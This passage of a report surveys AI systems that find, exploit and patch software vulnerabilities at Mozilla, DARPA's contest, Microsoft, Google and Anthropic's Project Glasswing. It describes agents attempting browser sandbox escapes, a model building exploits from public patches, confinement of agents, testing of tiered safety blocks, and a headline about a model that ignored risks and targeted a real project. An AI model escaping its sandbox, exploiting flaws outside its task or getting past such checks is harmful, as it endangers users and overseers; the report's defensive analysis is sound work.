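A high rating therefore doesn't mean a working exploit exists, or that one bug could take over a computer. A flaw in the JavaScript engine, for example, gives an attacker control only of a sandboxed process that handles a single site. To take over the computer, the attacker must also escape the browser sandbox and get past defences in the operating system, such as the placement of programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

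To compare finding bugs with exploiting them, Anthropic in its first study gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had reported and asked the model to use them to read and write a file on a target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, and both worked only because the researchers had removed the browser sandbox and some other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues predicted that models would not stay this weak at exploitation for long, and Xiao and colleagues' test of Mythos Preview on the same JavaScript engine soon showed they were right. Mozilla's practice of treating every serious memory error as exploitable now looks sensible.

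### What people still do

People at Mozilla write and review the fixes. More than 100 contributed code to the spring effort, while others tested fixes, triaged bugs and managed releases. Mozilla also wrote its own fixes for the bugs in Anthropic's first study, although its engineers said Claude's drafts had helped them trust the reports. At Google, models draft the fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. Mozilla's approach makes it less likely that an incomplete AI-written patch is released, but it required staff to work long days.

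Reviewers' time remains scarce. In mid-November Mozilla began requiring most outside contributors to ask for a bug and wait for confirmation before submitting a fix, according to Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu*. Mozilla cited the growing use of AI tools and the burden on reviewers. It is also trying out agents for simpler repairs. Its *Engineering Effectiveness Newsletter (Q2 2026 Edition)* (2026) describes one that monitors failed builds of Firefox and proposes a patch, which developers can hear about by email.

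At first, engineers watched the bug-finding agents live in a terminal and adjusted the instructions and the harness. Once this worked well, Mozilla ran many jobs in parallel, and engineers later audited the logs.

The logs showed that the agents had tried many times to escape the browser sandbox by altering JavaScript prototypes, and that an earlier change to Firefox had stopped them. A prototype is a shared object from which other objects can inherit behaviour, so an attacker who changes it can change the behaviour of many other objects. Outside researchers had used this technique against Firefox's parent process to escape the sandbox. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla had frozen the prototypes so that code could not change them. Failed attacks don't produce bug reports, so Mozilla learned that the frozen prototypes had stopped the agents only because people read the logs.

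Mozilla had asked the agents to attack the browser sandbox, so those attacks were part of their task. A log audit could also reveal actions outside the task, but only after an agent had taken them. Mozilla has not published how many logs its engineers read, or whether any of those logs showed an agent trying to leave its virtual machine.

### What the virtual machines can reach

Grinstead told Help Net Security that all scanning takes place in isolated virtual machines, which each have their own copy of Firefox's source code and "no means to publish their changes". When an analysis ends, the pipeline saves any findings to an internal database and destroys the machine it ran in. The altered versions of Firefox never enter the official source code, and Mozilla doesn't publish them anywhere outside its bug tracker.

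Disposable virtual machines suit agents that run attack code, because a successful attack on one machine can't affect the next job. But destroying a machine can't undo anything the agent has already sent out, and Mozilla has said little about that risk.

Mozilla has not disclosed whether the machines can reach the internet, whether an allowlist limits their connections or what credentials they hold. The machines have no means to publish changes, but this could mean either that they have no open network connection or only that they lack permission to edit the official code. They must have some way to reach the model and to store their findings.

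Firefox's source code is public, so the findings are the main thing to protect. A careful design would let each machine add files to the storage bucket but not read other machines' files, so that one compromised machine couldn't collect details of every unfixed flaw stored there. Mozilla may already do this. Google has described its network filter in more detail than Mozilla has, though Mozilla's agents need one more because they run the browser, which Google's scanning agents never do.

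### Getting fixes out before attackers use them

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). In October the research group Epoch AI tested how well this protects users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The goal was a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

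The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It recognised the disguised security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and combined several steps to get past the browser sandbox. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparation and experiments had already cost more than $100,000. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack, although Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

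Mozilla had already started to shorten the patch gap. It moved to weekly updates in the spring and later halved its main release cycle. It also keeps its regression tests secret until it ships the fix. A regression test checks that an old bug has not come back, so an attacker can use it to learn exactly how to trigger the bug.

In May, Mozilla planned to have the pipeline scan code changes as developers submit them, which would catch some bugs before they reach users and so before any patch gap can open. Antipov reports that by late October it was checking new changes for flaws. Mozilla has not published how many bugs these checks catch, whereas Google has given a monthly figure for Chrome.

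On 29 October Mozilla proposed a further defence, described in Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Mozilla wants to schedule fixes so that they don't expose flaws in content processes at the same time as flaws that allow a sandbox escape. Public code would then reveal at most half of what an attacker needs. Mozilla has not set a start date and says it doesn't want the plan to slow down repairs.

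The Epoch AI test suggests that staggering fixes would help only partly. In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 used one flaw from a public fix and a second that was not public. Mozilla fixed the second in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Staggered fixes would not have stopped those attacks, because the model found the second flaw without a public fix. The plan works best if Mozilla's own agents have already found most of the flaws that an attacker could use as the second step, and they had not found this one.

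In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can fix bugs and get the fixes to users quickly (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

### Making bug reports public early

In May 2026 Mozilla published twelve of the pipeline's bug reports much sooner than it normally would, having already shipped fixes for all of them. It called the early publication a calculated decision, citing the extraordinary interest in the work and the need for other software makers to act soon.

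The case for publishing the reports was strong. Many developers had learned to distrust AI-written bug reports, and a claim of 271 vulnerabilities was hard to judge from a blog post. The published reports let outsiders examine the evidence. They covered many parts of the browser and included a 20-year-old bug and another that fuzzers had missed for years. They show that the agents could find subtle bugs in heavily tested code, but not how good the average report was, because Mozilla selected them.

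Only people who had not yet updated Firefox were at risk. A bug report saves an attacker the work of deducing the flaw from the fix. Several of the twelve reports described sandbox escapes, which are useless on their own but valuable to an attacker who can already run code inside the sandbox. But the fixes were already public, and results with GLM 5.3 later showed that a capable model can find the flaw from a fix alone, so the reports probably helped less capable attackers most.

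Releasing a small sample once, after the fixes had shipped, was a reasonable tradeoff. Doing so routinely would be unwise, because a cheap model can now turn such details into attacks on people who update late. Mozilla appears to agree, since Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in November that it still restricts reports of fixed security bugs until most users have received the update.

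## Automatic proof and patching: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and Microsoft's MDASH

Mozilla's engineers write the fixes for the bugs their agents find, and Google's developers review the fixes that models draft. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, seven systems had to find, prove and repair flaws in open-source software with no human help. The results are an early measure of how far people can trust a machine's findings and fixes without checking them.

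### Seven systems on their own for 143 hours

Forty-two teams entered the contest, which began in 2023, and seven reached the final. In August 2025 DARPA awarded the $4 million first prize to Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that came second.

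Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven teams. Some of these researchers were on the winning team and others helped run the contest, so they have inside knowledge but aren't neutral.

The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers sent each system 53 tasks built from open-source C and Java programs, and 48 of these counted towards the score. The system searched a whole codebase in 16 of the scored tasks and examined a single change, like one a developer might submit, in the other 32. The tasks contained 63 planted flaws, most of them handmade imitations of old bugs, so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

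Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial language models. During the rounds, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and whatever they needed for their own builds, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. This was in effect a short allowlist, though its purpose was fair competition. The finalists managed their own Azure machines, so presumably each team decided how to confine its agents and the programs they attacked.

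Internet access would have spoiled the measurement. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a coding agent that still had its default web tools. After reading a bug description, it made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix. In another test, an agent found nearly the same fix in the project's Git history. Both agents' patches passed every check, but neither result showed that the model could repair the bug unaided.

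### Points for patches, and small penalties for bad ones

A proof of concept earned one or two points and a patch earned three to six, because a patch saves developers more work. Late submissions earned as little as half the full points. A patch had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of concept from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only the crash found by its own team would often fail.

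The penalty for mistakes was mild. A system that was right half the time on a task lost 6% of its points for that task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The team Fuzzing Brain submitted 60 patches, 14 of them correct, and lost about 8% of its score. Theori submitted 63, 20 of them correct, and fell from second place to third because of its 7% penalty. Most of these bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Even so, a volunteer maintainer who received 46 wrong patches along with 14 right ones would probably judge them more harshly than an 8% penalty implies.

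Other teams were far more accurate. Team Atlanta got 31 of 37 patches right and Trail of Bits got 19 of 24. Shellphish, a university team, got all 11 of its patches right. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and filtered patches strictly, but it repaired far fewer flaws than the winner.

### What the systems found, and what it cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of those 54. Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA says the systems patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

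The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the full database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches in the first count were for Java programs, and that the systems wrote three of them without a proof of concept. At that time the systems had not patched any of the six real flaws in C programs, although the maintainers had already fixed one.

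The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's widely quoted figure of about $152 per task is the average cost of a scored success, not of a repaired flaw. A success could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a bundle linking these. Dividing the total by the 54 distinct flaws that at least one system patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives roughly $6,600 per flaw. That figure is high partly because seven teams were working on the same bugs.

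Much of the ranking depended on reliability. One task used the network analyser Wireshark, whose 47 test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. This probably explains why two leading systems stopped scoring partway through the final. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them. An engineer might have spotted a full disk and cleared it in minutes, but the rules didn't allow anyone to step in.

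The organisers also tested triage by sending the systems 13 warnings, five of them false, in the format that code-scanning tools use. Two systems relied mainly on a model's judgement and got 10 and 9 right. Team Atlanta's system confirmed a warning only if it matched a crash the system had already produced. It answered eight and got two wrong because it linked false warnings to unrelated crashes.

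After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and tracked how the teams worked with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### MDASH: agents that argue about each finding

Several members of Team Atlanta later joined Microsoft and helped build a bug-finding system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft announced it in May 2026 in *Defense at AI speed*, which describes more than 100 specialised agents working in five stages.

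In the prepare stage, MDASH indexes the code and analyzes past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. In the scan stage, auditor agents examine the likely paths. If the target were the browser with the faulty caption timer, an auditor might report that `Tick()` uses an address that nothing clears. In the validate stage, agents called debaters argue for and against the finding. One might argue that a script can delete the player at any moment, and another that some check stops the timer first. The dedupe stage merges reports of the same flaw, for example when one patch would fix them all. If the type of bug allows it, the prove stage then builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it.

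MDASH divides the work among several models. A leading model does the hardest reasoning, a cheaper distilled model (one trained on a stronger model's output) handles much of the debating, and a second leading model gives an independent view. If a debater tries to refute a finding and fails, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. Anthropic's critic only tries to disprove the finding. A two-sided debate also includes a model that defends the finding, which helps when the bug is real but can also support a false one.

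Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample driver the company uses to interview security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and MDASH found all 21 with no false positives in one run. Microsoft has never published the code, so it almost certainly wasn't in the models' training data. Still, one run on one sample driver can't establish a false-positive rate for Windows.

Microsoft then ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. In `clfs.sys`, which manages log files, it found 96% of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. In `tcpip.sys`, which handles network traffic, it found all seven. These figures measure recall, the share of known flaws that a system finds. A system with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Microsoft's engineers also studied past vulnerabilities and their patches when they designed the agents, which may have helped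 on a test of past vulnerabilities. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future bugs MDASH will catch.

The new bugs are better evidence. Microsoft's May security update listed 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers found with MDASH, four of them critical. One was in the service that sets up encrypted connections for Windows. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory without copying the block itself, so it later freed the same block twice, once for each record. An attacker could cause this double free with two network packets and might then run code with very high privileges. The relevant code was spread over six files, and the strongest clue to the mistake was that one of them handled a similar copy correctly.

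### CyberGym and the 52 misses

CyberGym, the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.5 had almost solved by late 2025, contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the version Microsoft used, the system receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark is therefore a better test of proving that a flaw exists than of finding one unprompted. MDASH scored 88.45% in May, about five points ahead of the next entry.

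Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* later reported 96.5% for a rebuilt version using the same models. This score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one described. Microsoft doesn't give a separate score for the described flaws, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on this rule. A crash from an unexpected bug is still useful to a defender, but it makes a poor test for a patch, because the program could still crash after the patch fixes the described flaw.

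Microsoft traced each of the 52 cases MDASH missed to a stage. Eight of the misses occurred in the scan stage. Some descriptions were too vague to show where in a large codebase to look, and in other cases the agents prioritized the wrong files.

In ten cases the scan found the flaw but the validate stage rejected it as a false positive. In one of these, a use-after-free, the scan agent had written only that there was a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" tried to free the memory, and the debaters found no code that did. When Microsoft repeated the case with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the line and the function that freed the memory, which gave the debaters something definite to check. Microsoft can count such mistakes on a benchmark because it knows the answers, but in real code nobody learns about them unless somebody checks the rejected findings.

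The other 34 misses came from the prove stage. Many targets accept only complicated files, such as fonts or PDFs, and the agents couldn't make one valid enough to reach the flaw. Some programs took too long to build, and some crashes happened on MDASH's copy of the program but not on the benchmark's. Microsoft says proof is the main bottleneck in real use as well. Mozilla's harness, which drops every bug it can't reproduce, therefore probably discards some real flaws.

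Newer models solved between 19 and 23 of the 52 missed cases, depending on which model wrote the proofs. Microsoft's engineers also wrote a plug-in for `clfs.sys` that constructs a log file the driver will accept, which helped MDASH prove flaws in the driver.

Confirmed findings go to people as alerts beside the code on GitHub or as tasks in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's project-management service. They follow the same route as other changes, with an owner and a proposed fix. At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) said it was offering MDASH to more organisations and had connected it to its Defender security product. Microsoft Tech Community lists "fix guidance" among MDASH's functions, but the scores above measure only finding and proving vulnerabilities, not the quality of that guidance.

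### Where the triggering inputs run

Confinement matters most in the prove stage, which runs inputs designed to break Windows. Microsoft says the stage's agents build the target program and run their inputs against it, optionally using AddressSanitizer for C and C++ code. On CyberGym, the stage also submitted its inputs to the benchmark and collected the results automatically, so the agents could communicate with at least one other program.

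Neither *Beyond the benchmark* nor the earlier description of the five stages explains how Microsoft isolates this stage. They don't cover whether each job gets a disposable virtual machine, whether that machine can reach the internet or what credentials it holds. For engineering details, Microsoft refers readers to a separate technical blog series.

These questions are more pressing for Windows than for a browser, because ten of the 16 flaws from May were in code that runs in the kernel. A container normally shares its host's kernel, so proofs for these flaws should run in a virtual machine.

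But even a virtual machine may be too weak to contain the proofs for some of MDASH's targets. Microsoft's later list includes three flaws in Hyper-V, the company's software for running virtual machines, that could let an attacker run code. A proof for one of these flaws may attack the software meant to contain it. A cautious team would run such proofs on a separate physical computer with no connection to anything valuable, and Microsoft's engineers may well do so.

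### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A crash can confirm a finding, but a patch that passes its tests may still be wrong. Several studies have measured how often this happens.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual tests miss. They gave 178 known flaws in C and C++ programs to several repair tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex and their own tool, Kumushi. Each patch had to compile, stop the original crash and pass the project's existing tests. The researchers then spent 12 hours per flaw fuzzing for variants of that crash, and rejected any patch that didn't stop all of them. Finally, three people with experience in vulnerability research reviewed each remaining patch without knowing which tool had written it, and decided by majority vote whether it repaired the underlying defect or only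 suppressed the crash.

| Patches remaining after each check | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attempted | 178 | 178 |
| Compiles, stops the crash, passes existing tests | 174 | 175 |
| Also stops the crashes found by 12 hours of fuzzing | 153 | 152 |
| Also repairs the underlying defect, according to the judges | 119 | 129 |

Codex looked almost perfect after the first set of checks, but 55 of those 174 patches (32%) failed a later one. Fuzzing caught 21, and the human judges caught another 34. A few of the fuzzing crashes may have come from unrelated bugs. The patches were also hard to judge, and any two judges agreed on Codex's patches about 81% of the time.

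A flaw in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, shows how a patch can pass all the automatic checks and leave a hole. The library keeps a cursor that marks its place in the text. When it has to stop early, it points the cursor at the start of an empty piece of text. Another function later moves the cursor back by one, to a position before the start, and the program then reads memory it shouldn't. Simplified, the two tools repaired it like this:

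```c
/* Codex: relies on a status flag */
if (state == FINISHED) return NULL;
cursor = cursor - 1;

/* Kumushi: checks the position itself */
if (cursor > start) cursor = cursor - 1;
```

Codex's version works if the library has already set its status to "finished". If the program reaches this line after emptying the text but before changing the status, the cursor still moves too far back. None of the tests or fuzzing inputs exposed that path. Kumushi's version prevents the cursor from moving past the start, whatever the status. Codex had focused on where the crash appeared and had never opened the function that emptied the text.

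Other patches fix the vulnerability but break a feature. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gives an example from PHP, a language for building websites. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and a bug made it crash by treating some non-text values as text. One plausible patch reports an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests. But PHP deliberately lets programmers mix numbers and text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9. With the patch, it produces an error, which breaks any website that relies on it.

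The PHP developers' fix came with a new test for this case. The same study collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects whose developers had added such tests, and hid the tests from the agents. With Claude Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those, again about a third, failed the developers' tests. The projects' older tests caught few of these 33. A failure doesn't always mean the program is still vulnerable. The PHP patch, for example, was safe but too strict.

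The gap was widest in C and C++, the languages of browsers and much of Windows. Patches from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, stopped the crash in 92% of the 25 C and C++ cases but passed the developers' tests in only 36%. Across all languages, the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests fell from 44% with that model to 33% with Opus 4.7. More capable models have come out since, so the current figure may be lower.

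Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on the contest's 63 planted flaws, using a model from early 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of them wrong. A simpler agent produced 57, of which 26 were wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and another caused a memory leak.

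The design of these tests strongly affects the results. In *Why LLMs Fail*, the model wrote Java fixes from a prompt and the researchers tested them afterwards. Only about a quarter of the patches were fully correct. An agent that can compile and test its own work has a considerable advantage.

People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites one that still let attackers run code through PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files. For this reason, Wang and colleagues didn't treat the developers' own patches as the correct answer. The studies don't measure how often human fixes fail under the same checks, so we can't tell from them whether AI patches are worse.

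Some automatic checks clearly help. The more accurate systems in DARPA's contest tested a patch against several proofs of concept, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the patch. About a fifth of the patches from the two highest-scoring teams were still wrong. Nobody has measured how much each check contributed, because the systems differed in too many other ways.

### How CodeMender checks its patches

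CodeMender, the Google DeepMind agent that Chrome runs on new code, combines many of these checks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by its launch in October 2025. Much like the critic in Chrome's fixing loop, a second model compares the code before and after each change to look for anything the patch might have broken.

CodeMender also uses fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers, according to The Decoder. Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It could catch the bad PHP patch if one of the inputs mixed a number with text. An SMT solver determines mathematically whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. For the libxml2 flaw, an engineer could ask whether the cursor can be at the start of the text while the status is not yet "finished". If the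 solver finds that it can, Codex's patch is incomplete. The answer is only as accurate as the description of the program the solver receives, and describing a whole browser this way would be very difficult.

Google now sells CodeMender to other companies. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* explains that the agent runs on Google's servers and sends commands to a program on the customer's machine. That program compiles the code, runs tests and tries to exploit suspected flaws. It can do this inside an isolated environment that limits individual processes, but this isolation is optional. Without it, the agent runs attack code directly on the customer's machine. The isolation is also weaker than the virtual machine that Anthropic recommends for this work.

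The customer's program sends Google selected files, details of the vulnerabilities and proposed patches, but not the whole codebase. Google keeps this data for up to seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner. Google Cloud says a developer must approve each patch before it enters the code.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to its fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The pipeline tests the patch in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. Google's engineers then review it before sending it to the maintainers. The pipeline doesn't send patches to projects that forbid AI-written code.

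Google describes its engineers' review of patches as a temporary measure for the beta. If it ends, volunteer maintainers may become the first people to examine each patch. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 174 of Codex's patches passed the same three tests that Kilian and Ingram list, but nearly a third of those patches later proved inadequate. CodeMender's other checks may well catch more mistakes. Google could find out by counting how many patches its engineers reject during the beta, and it should publish that number before handing the review to volunteers.

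## Project Glasswing: restricting access to the model and protecting unfixed findings

Anthropic's Project Glasswing limits who can use a model, unlike the guardrails at Google, Mozilla and Microsoft, which limit what an agent can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Selected organisations would get it first, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

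### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic expected them to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission). It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

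Mythos Preview's early findings help explain the caution. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

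On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company didn't say what they were, so outsiders can't judge how well a typical partner protects the model or the list of flaws it produces.

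In June, the US government also restricted access by imposing export controls on a newer model, Mythos 5, and on Fable 5, a version for general use that blocks most security work. Anthropic had to suspend both. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved US organisations, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

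In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes what each allows:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
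|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus penetration tests on systems the user may test | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

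Existing Glasswing members moved to the third tier. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

Anthropic tested the blocks on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten challenges that each required a multistage attack, making five attempts at each. With the ordinary blocks, the model never got past the first prompt in 50 attempts. It completed four attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. The model would therefore be far more useful to an attacker who got into a higher tier, so the vetting matters a great deal. It is harder to tell how well the ordinary blocks would stop someone who disguised an attack as routine work.

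### Found, confirmed, reported and fixed

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the slow steps.

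By October, Anthropic was reporting that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that this figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. These counts don't show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

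Anthropic has published much more about its own scans of open-source software. By 22 May it had scanned over 1,000 projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587, or about 91%, were real. They agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, so the model often rated real bugs too severely.

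Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers had probably fixed bugs without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) has newer totals. They cover flaws of every severity, so the table compares them with the equivalent totals from May.

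| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 (94%) | 4,458 (88%) |

The share without a patch fell slightly, but the number nearly tripled to 4,458. Not all of these are real vulnerabilities, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the firms' independent check. By then the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had come through them. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them.

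Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its firms reviewed were real, but *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic also lowered its count of reports after discovering that many described the same bugs as others. Some maintainers had therefore received more than one report of the same bug.

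Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the results "underwhelming" in an analysis covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixes. The dashboard's count of 629 patches is higher, probably because the ledger doesn't identify a finding until its disclosure period ends, but it is still small compared with the number of reports.

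The same article reports that Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By early November he had examined 34 of them. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. These results are much worse than the firms' 94.2%, though Anthropic may not have sent these reports through the firms. One project can't establish an overall error rate, but this one shows how much checking a maintainer may have to do when nobody has checked the reports first.

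### Why a list of unfixed flaws is dangerous

Each full report in Anthropic's files gives the project, the flaw's location in the code and the steps to reproduce it, and may include a proof of concept. A thief who copied the files would get thousands of flaws with their severity ratings. Users couldn't protect themselves by updating, because no update would exist yet.

One finding shows how useful such a file could be to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking site that looked completely genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

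Anthropic therefore publishes only a hash of each finding at first. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can practically recover the file from the code. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can hash it and compare the two codes. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash and hasn't altered it since. The ledger shows a finding's severity once Anthropic has told the maintainer, but doesn't name the project until the disclosure period ends.

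This protects the public page well. But Anthropic, the outside firms and the maintainers hold full reports, and a thief could steal them from any one of these. Anthropic could reduce the risk by giving each firm only the findings it is checking and keeping the proofs of concept separate from the descriptions. It hasn't said whether it does this.

Secrecy can also harm defenders, because a flaw in a shared component may affect companies that know nothing about it. Glasswing's partners first asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic loosened these in May so that partners could share important information more widely, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been pressing privately for such a change because the programme excluded most of them. Sharing a finding with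 the people who can fix it is worth the extra risk of a leak, but most others need only a warning and a way to protect themselves, not the proof of concept.

### Shorter deadlines

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms a finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic labels the report as AI-discovered, includes a possible patch if it has one, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It discloses the vulnerability when the deadline passes or a patch comes out, whichever happens first, but withholds the full technical details for longer to give users time to update.

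In November Anthropic shortened most of these periods for reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

| | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for a reply before contacting an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
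| Wait after a patch before publishing full details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is close to a fix can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. Google's Project Zero reached a similar conclusion and will cut its own 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Project Zero applies one deadline to all flaws, arguing that a bug's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

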